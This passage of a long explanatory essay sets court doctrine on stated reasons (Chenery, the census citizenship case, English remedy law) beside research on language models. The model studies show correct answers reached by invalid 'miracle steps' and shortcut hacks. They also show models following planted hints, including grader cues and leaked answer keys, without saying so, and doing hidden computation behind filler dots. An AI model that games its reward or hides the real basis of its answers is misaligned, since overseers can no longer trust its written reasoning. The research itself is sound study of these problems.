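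The losing side must also have had fair warning. Virginia's courts won't use a new reason if the loser didn't know at trial that she might need evidence against it. Courts disagree about how strict to be when the winner never raised the reason at trial. In November 2025, in Gaddy v. Sherard, Georgia's Court of Appeals held 2–1 that it could affirm on such a ground. According to Daly, the court doesn't have to, but is more likely to under four circumstances: the new ground is a question of law, the question is neither novel nor complex, the trial brought out all the relevant facts, and the parties argued the point at trial.

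The rule also lets a party use a new argument only to defend a decision in its favour, not to overturn one it didn't appeal. In *Helvering v. Pfeiffer* (1937), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as Gowran's case, the government tried the same theory on $200,000 that the Board had found not to be taxable. The Court refused to consider the theory because the government hadn't appealed that finding.

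### The two Chenery rulings

In the leading case on agencies, the Federal Water Service Corporation wanted to reorganize. It owned shares in water, gas and electricity companies, and it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. While the SEC considered a series of plans between 1937 and 1940, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. The latest plan would have converted those shares into stock, with a book value of about $1.16 million, in a new company.

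The SEC accepted that the managers had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it held that managers were in a position of trust and shouldn't trade in their company's shares during a reorganization. The managers had to surrender their shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders could convert theirs. The SEC said it was only applying principles that courts had already established.

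In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the majority found that courts had established no principle against managers buying and selling their company's shares, as long as the managers didn't abuse their position. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better reason. They argued that the SEC knew from long experience that managers have so much control over the timing and content of a reorganization that only a strict rule could prevent abuse.

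The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to prevent such abuses. But the SEC hadn't relied on that reason when it made the order, so the order couldn't stand, and the Court sent the case back (a remand). Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two others, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough. He wrote that the Court could make the SEC "use more words", but that this would hardly make its purpose any clearer.

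Black turned out to be right about the result. In 1945 the SEC again refused to let the managers convert their shares, this time for policy reasons. It pointed out that managers draw up the reorganization plan, can change it at any time, and control the dividends and accounts that affect the share price. A manager buying shares has a reason to use those powers to keep the price low, and it would be practically impossible to prove that he hadn't. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, explaining that in 1943 it had rejected only the SEC's reasons and had left open whether the SEC could reach the same result for better ones.

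Justice Robert Jackson found this absurd, and Felix Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined his dissent. The order was the same and there was no new evidence. Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". He also objected that no law or rule had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them.

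The remand was useful even though the managers lost again. The SEC had never decided the policy question, and it could have concluded that honest purchases were harmless. It also had to give reasons that investors could examine and that later managers could cite against it.

A more serious worry is that the SEC already knew which result it wanted. The 1943 ruling stops an agency's lawyers from making up new reasons in court, but the agency can still do so after a remand. The SEC may well have believed its second explanation. But another agency could give good reasons it hadn't relied on, as Ingrid could have by citing reliable crime statistics after a black cat convinced her that a neighbourhood was dangerous.

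### Why agencies get the stricter rule

Frankfurter's explanation was about who has the authority to decide. If a case depends on a fact that only a jury can find, an appeal court can't find it when the jury hasn't. Congress had likewise asked the SEC, not the courts, to judge whether a reorganization was "fair and equitable", so a court that upheld the order for a policy reason of its own would be doing the SEC's job.

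This also explains why Gowran's case is different. Once the facts were settled, the law determined whether he owed the tax, so any court could work out the answer, just as a marker can check a simplification of 16/64 without reading the working. But the SEC could reasonably have decided for or against the managers, so a court can't first establish that the SEC's result was correct and then look for a reason to support it. Within limits, the result is lawful because the SEC chose it for an acceptable reason.

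*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) argues that the conventional explanations for the Chenery rule are inadequate. Some courts have attributed the rule to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, but Congress passed that act in 1946, after the first Chenery ruling, and it doesn't mention the rule. Others say a court can't review a decision unless it knows the reasons, but courts uphold statutes for reasons Congress never gave and trial judgments for reasons the judge never gave.

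Stack bases the Chenery rule on the limits to Congress's power to delegate. Congress can make law without explaining itself, but when it lets an agency make decisions that bind people, he argues, the Constitution requires Congress to give the agency a standard to follow and the agency to state its grounds for using the power. Courts still talk about the first requirement. Stack finds the second in older cases and thinks the Chenery rule now enforces it. The rule ensures that the responsible officials, not just their lawyers, have adopted the reasons, and it makes arbitrary decisions harder.

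His argument accounts for why courts supply reasons for Congress's laws but not for agency decisions. Discretion alone can't account for this, because Congress has more of it than any agency. Voters can remove members of Congress whose laws they dislike but can't remove an SEC commissioner, so it matters more that commissioners explain themselves.

*Chenery Unmasked* disputes that the Constitution requires the rule, arguing that judges invented it to make agencies act responsibly and to save courts' time. The article argues that the rule is too rigid, because a reason offered later is sometimes sensible, and that courts already evade it. It recommends that courts openly decide case by case whether to apply it.

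The argument from discretion also implies that the rule should relax when an agency has no discretion, and there are signs of this. In Loper Bright (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* describes a later ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court held that if a statute gives the agency no discretion, judges decide for themselves what it means and have no reason to ask why the agency changed its interpretation. On a pure question of law, the agency is in much the same position as the Board in Gowran's case.

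### When trial judges must show their work

If discretion is what matters, appeal courts should sometimes treat trial judges like agencies. California's do so in class actions, where one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims, but only if the trial judge certifies them as a class. When a judge refuses, the appeal court looks only at the reasons the judge gave. If those are wrong, it must reverse the decision, even if the evidence could have supported a refusal on other grounds.

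Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco judge, looked for the origins of this exception and concluded that they are lost. Shatz reports Karnow's own justification, which is that trial judges have so much discretion over certification that an appeal court is badly placed to say whether the result is correct, and so "it can only guard the process". Frankfurter could have made the same argument about the SEC.

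Trial judges also have discretion over many smaller matters, so discretion can't be the whole explanation. Shatz adds that these orders usually decide the case, which makes them too important to judge by their result alone.

California makes two other exceptions, for different reasons. One is that a statute requires a judge who orders a new trial to specify her grounds. The other concerns nonsuits, in which a judge ends a case early because the plaintiff's evidence is too weak. An appeal court can uphold a nonsuit only on grounds that the judge gave or that the defendant raised when asking for it. Otherwise the plaintiff might lose because of a gap in her evidence that she could have filled if somebody had pointed it out.

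### When a remand would be pointless

Courts also make exceptions for agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error caused harm, which is hard to reconcile with sending back every badly reasoned decision. The Supreme Court discussed this conflict in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans, meant to deter new smokers from taking up the products, would be "critical" to their applications. The FDA then decided, for efficiency, not to read the plans of the companies in this case. It refused to let them sell dessert, candy and fruit flavours because they hadn't shown with strong enough evidence that these had benefits over tobacco flavour.

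By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that ignoring the plans was a mistake. It argued that the mistake had made no difference, because it had since read almost identical plans from other companies and turned them down too. A lower court, the Fifth Circuit, had rejected this argument because it thought a court could excuse an agency's mistake only if the law would have forced the agency to reach the same result anyway.

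The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was too strict. If an agency relies on many factual findings and only one is wrong, for example, a court needn't send the decision back when the error clearly had no bearing on it. But the Court doubted the FDA's proposal, which would have made the companies prove that the mistake had a substantial bearing on the decision. It preferred Judge Henry Friendly's 1969 view that a court should generally send a case back if the agency relied on a bad reason, even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result with better reasoning.

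The Court didn't settle on a test. It told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, with what The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) calls "little additional guidance".

The law professor Nicholas Bagley, in Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*, wants courts to forgive more agency mistakes. He found that every federal appeals court already excuses some, most often in immigration and disability cases. He doubts that excusing a few more would make agencies careless, because officials can't predict which mistakes a court will forgive and have other reasons to do their jobs properly. This judgement about how officials behave is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it.

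Agencies that say they would have decided the same way are usually guessing, but the FDA could point to its later refusals. However, it had already refused more than a million flavoured products in 2021, and approving one later because of its marketing plan would have undermined the agency's defence of the 2021 refusals. So the later decisions may not show what the FDA would have done if it had read the plans with an open mind from the start.

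### When the stated reason isn't the real one

The SEC lost in 1943 because its stated reason didn't support its order. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2019, the stated reason did support the government's decision but didn't seem to be the real reason for it. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the information to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act.

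The Court found that Ross could reasonably have added the question for that reason. But internal documents suggested that he hadn't. Ross had started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why he wanted it and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which had anything to do with the Voting Rights Act.

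The Department of Justice's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. Ross's staff and advisers then contributed much of the letter in which the department requested the data. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the department declined.

The Court accepted that officials often have political reasons they don't mention, and that a court can't reject a good stated reason just because there were others. But Ross had given only one reason, and it "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back because accepting made-up reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring agencies to explain themselves. It didn't rule that a citizenship question was unlawful.

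Ross's written argument could be valid and still have played no part in his decision, and nobody could have detected this by reading his memo. Language models' explanations can have the same fault. The judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal material that they would normally never see. A court usually considers only the agency's explanation and the official record, and looks into officials' motives only if there is strong evidence of bad faith.

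Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented on this point. He said that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he feared that opponents of any controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand the agency's internal papers. That is a real drawback, and officials who expect such demands may also put less in writing, just as a pupil with a doubtful method does better to leave out her working. But if courts never looked behind the stated reason, an agency could satisfy them by having a good lawyer write an adequate one.

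Unlike the remand in Chenery, this one changed the result. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext* (2019) reports that the government at first said it would go ahead without the question, before President Trump reopened the matter on Twitter. The 2020 census didn't include the question. But the government was short of time, so the omission doesn't prove that it could never have found an acceptable reason.

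### The English test

For England and Wales, Parliament has answered the question that the U.S. Supreme Court left open in 2025, and its answer favours the government more than Friendly's does. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, added in 2015, requires a judge who finds that a public body acted unlawfully to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different had the body acted lawfully. The judge can disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before 2015, judges could refuse a remedy but generally did so only if the same outcome was inevitable.

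Suppose a council refuses a trader a licence without reading the letters supporting her, which it was legally required to consider. If it would very probably have refused her anyway, the refusal stands. The government argued for the change on the grounds that minor procedural mistakes shouldn't cause long and expensive delays when they didn't affect the outcome.

The statute doesn't define "highly likely" as a percentage. Suppose judges refuse a remedy in 100 cases where they are 90% sure that the outcome would have been the same, and they are right in 90 of them. The other ten claimants would have got a different outcome from a lawful decision, but they get no remedy. Sending all 100 cases back would help those ten, but public bodies would also have to reconsider 90 cases in which the result wouldn't change.

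Critics doubt that judges can make these predictions so accurately. The judge Robert Megarry warned in 1969, in John v Rees, that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". In 2014, while Parliament was still considering the change, its Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that a lower threshold could leave unlawful decisions without a remedy.

The test also pushes judges towards the kind of decision that Frankfurter said they had no authority to make. To predict what a council would have done, a judge has to think about how strong the case for a licence was, which is a question for the council. The Court of Appeal recognized the danger in 2020, in a case about a third runway at Heathrow airport, and warned judges not to stray into the merits of the decision. (The UK Supreme Court later reversed the result on other grounds.)

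A judge applying the English test to the SEC's first order might well have predicted, correctly, that the SEC would treat the managers the same way for better reasons. But her main evidence would have been the arguments of the SEC's own lawyers. English judges have the same difficulty, because the people who know most about what a public body would have done are usually the officials defending its decision.

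## How language models reach correct answers by invalid steps

Researchers can study lucky answers more systematically in language models than in pupils or officials, because they can make a model attempt many problems repeatedly and read every attempt. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with an outcome reward. They then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 maths problems, mostly from competitions, and looked for correct answers with faulty working. An AI model drafted a list of the faults, and four people with advanced mathematical training checked and refined it.

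| Kind of false positive | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0, but *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the top plus the bottom, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few examples | Sees that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
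| "Miracle steps" | Solves a wrong equation to get *x* = −827, then writes the correct *x* = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be | 18 |
| Errors that don't matter | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of *x*, ignoring its sign | 15 |

These faults aren't equally serious. The most common one is also among the easiest to repair, because a pupil who forgot to rule out *x* = 0 can add the missing line. Numerical coincidences and miracle steps, which make up a third of the cases, leave no argument to repair. Mang and colleagues' example of a numerical coincidence is a pupil striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

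### Three faults in one solution

One of the model's solutions contains three of these faults. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g*, from the positive whole numbers to the positive whole numbers, such that

$$g^{f(n)}(n)+f^{g(n)+1}(n)=1+f(n+1)-g(n+1)$$

for every *n*. Here *f*²(*n*) means *f*(*f*(*n*)), not the square of *f*(*n*). The only such pair is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1.

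The model first tries *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = *n*. At *n* = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so it rejects that pair. It then tries *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1 and *g*(*n*) = *n*, gets 4 and 2, and rejects that too. Next it tries the correct pair, without explaining where it came from. Both sides are 2 at *n* = 1, so the model declares the pair a solution. It has checked only one value of *n*, although one line of algebra would have shown that both sides equal *n* + 1 for every *n*.

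The hard part is proving that no other pair works. The model substitutes the pair it has just accepted, *g*(*n*) = 1 and *f*(*n*) = *n*, but incorrectly evaluates *f*²(*n*) as *n*². This gives *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1. The model notes that this equation doesn't hold for every *n* and concludes that its pair is the only solution. If the calculation had been right, it would have shown that the pair isn't a solution. Mang and colleagues class this as an error that doesn't affect the answer, which is true only because the model didn't reject the pair as its result implied it should.

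The sudden appearance of the correct pair has been called a miracle step. This one is easier to explain than most, because a constant function is a natural third guess. Mathematicians often find candidates by guessing too, so the missing proof is a bigger problem than the guess.

### Whether the model already knew the answer

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer, without reasoning, and collected its 64 most probable answers. Across four sets of problems, the correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of the problems. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other kinds of false positive.

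These rates are far above chance. In one of the four sets, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

Mang and colleagues think memorization is probably part of the explanation. The model may have seen a problem and its answer during pre-training, and memorized the answer but not how to derive it. When its derivation fails, it can skip to the memorized answer.

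Mang and colleagues consider three other explanations. The problems might be easy enough to solve without writing anything down, but the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt even when it does reason. The answers might be easy to guess, but an AIME answer can be any of a thousand numbers, and answers in another set, OlympiadBench, include formulas and functions. Or the model might use clues in the question to narrow down the possibilities. They doubt this because they would expect clues to help much less on OlympiadBench, but success rates on the two sets were similar.

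The paper's lists of candidate answers make the use of clues look more plausible than the paper allows. One AIME problem is about a triangle with a circumradius of 13, and its answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates listed, 12 are multiples of 13. Another problem asks for how many starting numbers up to 2024 the second player can win a game. The answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024, and the candidates include numbers very close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2024. These candidates look like guesses built from the numbers in the question, though memory could still help the model choose among them.

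The difference between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence for memorization. The researchers found only 21 miracle steps, so the gap could be partly due to chance, and they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A better test would use problems written after the model was trained, because the model could not have memorized their answers but could still use clues in the questions.

Knowing an answer seems to be different from being able to reason about it. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find faulty steps in written solutions, with and without showing them the correct answer. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

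### A mark scheme as the reward

Mang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by rewarding the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, wrote a 10-point mark scheme for each training problem. The schemes were supposed to accept any valid method but penalize gaps such as miracle steps. The researchers trained a second small model to apply the schemes and used its score in place of the outcome reward.

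Each model attempted each of the 30 AIME problems 1,024 times. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The success rate was 26.7% for the model trained with the outcome reward and 62.6% for the model trained with the mark schemes. In a wider comparison, the number of miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

The improvement looks much smaller for individual answers. People who checked the models' correct solutions judged about 38% of them unsound after outcome training and 33% after training with mark schemes. Both results can be true because only one of a model's 1,024 attempts has to be good. The model trained with mark schemes also got at least one correct answer, with or without sound reasoning, on 84% of the AIME problems, compared with 58% for the outcome-trained model.

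The kind of fault changed more than the overall rate did. In one problem, each of six rounds reflects a point in the *x*-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. Two rounds always return a point to its starting place, so six rounds do too, and the answer is (−7, −1).

The outcome-trained model treated each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because two and six are both even. For four rounds, the same method would have given the wrong answer, (−7, 3). The model trained on mark schemes correctly used the fact that two rounds cancel out to reach its answer, but made a slip while checking it. Both solutions count as false positives, although only the first method is likely to fail on the next problem. After the new training, errors that don't affect the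 answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer working has more room for slips.

Gemini wrote the mark schemes and also judged whether the AIME solutions were sound, which could have biased the comparison. Human checks suggest that it didn't favour either model, since it rejected 16% to 17% of the solutions that people accepted from each. The effect of the mark schemes themselves is less clear, because the small model may have improved by learning from a much stronger one. Mang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run the experiment that would separate the two effects.

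### Stronger models on harder problems

Mang and colleagues also tested four models that were among the best in September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 among 27, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had 11 among 26, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had 12 among 25.

These rates don't apply to maths problems in general, because the researchers chose 32 problems that the small model had solved at least once in 32 attempts but never by sound reasoning. The models are now old. Also, o4-mini often wrote so little that the graders struggled to follow its reasoning, which may have raised its rate.

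One of the 32 problems is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Each row after the first begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. Gemini and Claude used the match between the last digits for rows 1 and 21 to conclude, without proof, that the digits repeat. They do repeat every 20 rows, because the sum of row *n* is 2ⁿ − *n*, but one match isn't enough to show this. For example, the digits for rows 2 and 4 also match, but the digits don't repeat every two rows.

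The graders were sometimes strict. On one geometry problem, they faulted all four models for not considering that points listed as D, E, C and F might lie on the line in a different order.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found an even higher rate of correct answers with unsound reasoning on olympiad problems, using two other now-dated models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models correctly answered 117 of 146 problems, but maths graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest in the set, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. The students applied a high standard, failing a solution for any logical gap. But in many olympiad problems the answer is fairly easy to guess and the main task is the proof, as with the pair of functions above.

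### How often models do this in 2026

Newer models still reach correct answers by bad reasoning, but estimates of how often depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for "hacks", meaning correct answers in which the model used a shortcut in place of the step the problem was supposed to test.

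By one count, hacks made up 24% of the correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 21% from GPT-5.5, 11% from Kimi K3 and 8% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model from 2025, was 44%. On easy problems, shortcuts appeared in about 2% of solutions.

Some of these hacks are sound. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is that number. A model worked out that the primes must be close to the number's sixth root, about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right. Most of the hacks were less rigorous. The most common were guesses at a formula or an answer, which the model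 then checked only for consistency with the question.

Ren and colleagues used a panel of AI models to find the hacks. When they compared the panel with human experts on about 300 solutions, it missed 39% of the hacks the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had accepted. The panel found slightly fewer hacks overall than the experts did, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. That doesn't follow for models that rarely use shortcuts. With those error rates, a model that really used them in 10% of its solutions would appear to use them in 21%. (The panel must make fewer false accusations on easy problems, or it couldn't have reported 2%.)

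AI judges can also be too lenient. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that when the final answer was still right, three AI judges mostly missed errors that researchers had planted in the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues report a much lower rate of serious faults. They sorted their 24 correct physics answers with flawed working by how much the error mattered. In eight, the model was exploring an idea or later corrected itself. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that made no difference. The argument for the answer failed in only two, or about 1% of all the correct answers. The labellers could see the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook.

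In one of those two solutions, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. It answered "down" because the vibration's amplitude decreases, but the question was about frequency. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. The other question was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

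On at least one kind of task, the best models no longer seem to reach correct answers by invalid steps. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes a formal logic test where researchers could compare a model's intermediate steps with certified values. They were able to check 219 correct answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and 262 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of them had sound derivations.

Weaker models did badly on a part of the test where the rules contradict themselves. A statement counts as true if it holds in every consistent reading of the rules. Contradictory rules have no consistent reading, so every statement counts as true. A model that overlooks the contradiction can still answer "true" by following the rules in the ordinary way. A Qwen model recognized that there was no consistent reading in only 1 of its 23 correct answers, and Meta's Llama 3 did so in none of its 25.

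### Pictures and patients

Two errors can also cancel out when a model describes a picture. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model counting the horses in a photograph of a field. It missed a pale pony on the far left and invented a pink horse behind a fence in the lower right corner, so its total of four was correct.

Lu and colleagues found about 20,600 false positives among some 230,000 responses that the model produced during training. That is 9% of all responses and about 15% of those with a correct answer. The researchers counted a response only if two AI models both flagged it as faulty. People then checked 1,000 of these cases and confirmed 95.8%.

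*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an early image-reading version of GPT-4 on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 82% correctly, compared with 78% for physicians working without reference books. But the physicians found a flaw in the model's explanation for 35.5% of its correct answers.

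Most of the flaws were in how the model read the image. For example, it correctly diagnosed one patient with malignant syphilis but failed to attribute two skin lesions, seen from different angles, to the same cause. In other cases the reasoning was incomplete. The model once chose the right explanation for a patient's abnormal pupils without properly ruling out a similar condition with a very different cause.

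Only one physician judged each explanation in the main analysis, and when a second physician reviewed 34 cases, the two agreed only moderately about the images. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. The weaker ones may therefore have missed some, and the true rate could be higher than 35.5%.

More recent evidence is mixed. In a case from *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participants had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ten models' scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning always differed by less than three points in 3,033 combinations of model and case, and concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But a model could score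 well on both by recognizing a disease from a familiar pattern and then writing the textbook explanation.

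## When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

Checking the steps can't show whether the explanation led to the diagnosis or the model recognized a familiar disease and added the explanation afterwards, because the text would look the same in both cases.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for models that drive cars. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and then plots the car's path. If each stage produces the next, each must be consistent with the one before, so an inconsistency is evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. But consistency doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the model could plot the path directly from the camera images and write a matching explanation. Suppose the car changes lanes and the stated reason is a fallen tree. To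 test that reason, researchers have to remove the tree from the image and see whether the car goes straight on.

Many researchers trust the written reasoning anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, that pushed the model towards one answer. The answers shifted, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cue. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the chain of thought can't be the only route from the question to the answer in such cases.

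In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

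Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another AI model then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

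| Hint | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that seem to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | Someone got into the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

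The overall rate was 70%, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models weren't consistently more open.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The percentages also depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got 70%, 74% and 83%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the methods gave 68% and 99%.

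METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out another problem caused by guessing, in an earlier Anthropic version of the test. The hints in that version pointed to the right answer, and a model counted as unfaithful if it switched from wrong to right without mentioning the hint. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, but 16 of those right the second time.

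Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, then gets 60 of them right when given hints and mentions the hint in 15 of those 60 answers. The measured disclosure rate is 25%, but if the model would have got 31 right on a second try without hints, the hints may explain only 29 of the 60 correct answers, and the true rate could be about half.

Young's misleading hints produced wrong answers. A false positive requires a hint that leads to the right answer, and models may acknowledge those hints less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covers only one model, but it suggests that tests with misleading hints could overstate how often models acknowledge the hints that lead them to right answers.

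*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful, because we shouldn't expect a model's internal computation to translate neatly into a series of steps. This is a fair defence of small omissions, but a hint that changed the answer is the kind of important cause that Barez and colleagues think a chain of thought should include.

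### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The hint test checks whether the chain of thought leaves something out. Another early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the chain affects the answer at all.

In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. Its written reasoning multiplies the two figures and gets the right answer, 7.2%. In one test, the researchers cut off reasoning like this after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they planted a mistake and let the model continue from there. When they changed the 24% to 20% in this reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer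 therefore depended on the written steps.

The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models can often answer confidently without the written reasoning.

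*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* challenges this measure, and Lanham and colleagues' own figures illustrate the problem. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without written reasoning. The two sets of answers could therefore differ on at most 8% of the questions, however much the model relied on its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may be faithful even if editing it doesn't change the answer. A pupil may simplify 16/64 in her head and then write down exactly what she did. Changing her written working wouldn't change her answer, even though the original was accurate.

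Reasoning also tends to fail the cutting test and the hint test on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful explanations were more common when the model leaned only weakly towards an answer. Chains that made no difference to the answer occurred mostly when the model leaned strongly.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with a row of dots, to test whether the model only needed more room to compute. The dots didn't help in 2023, but they can now. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler improves performance, and that the best filler varies from model to model. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that leading models can work through several steps of a problem while writing nothing but dots or a counting sequence. The researchers could recover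 the intermediate values from the models' internal states with 82–94% accuracy. That may be harder for a diagnosis, which may not break down into steps as neatly as their tasks did.

### Asking the question both ways

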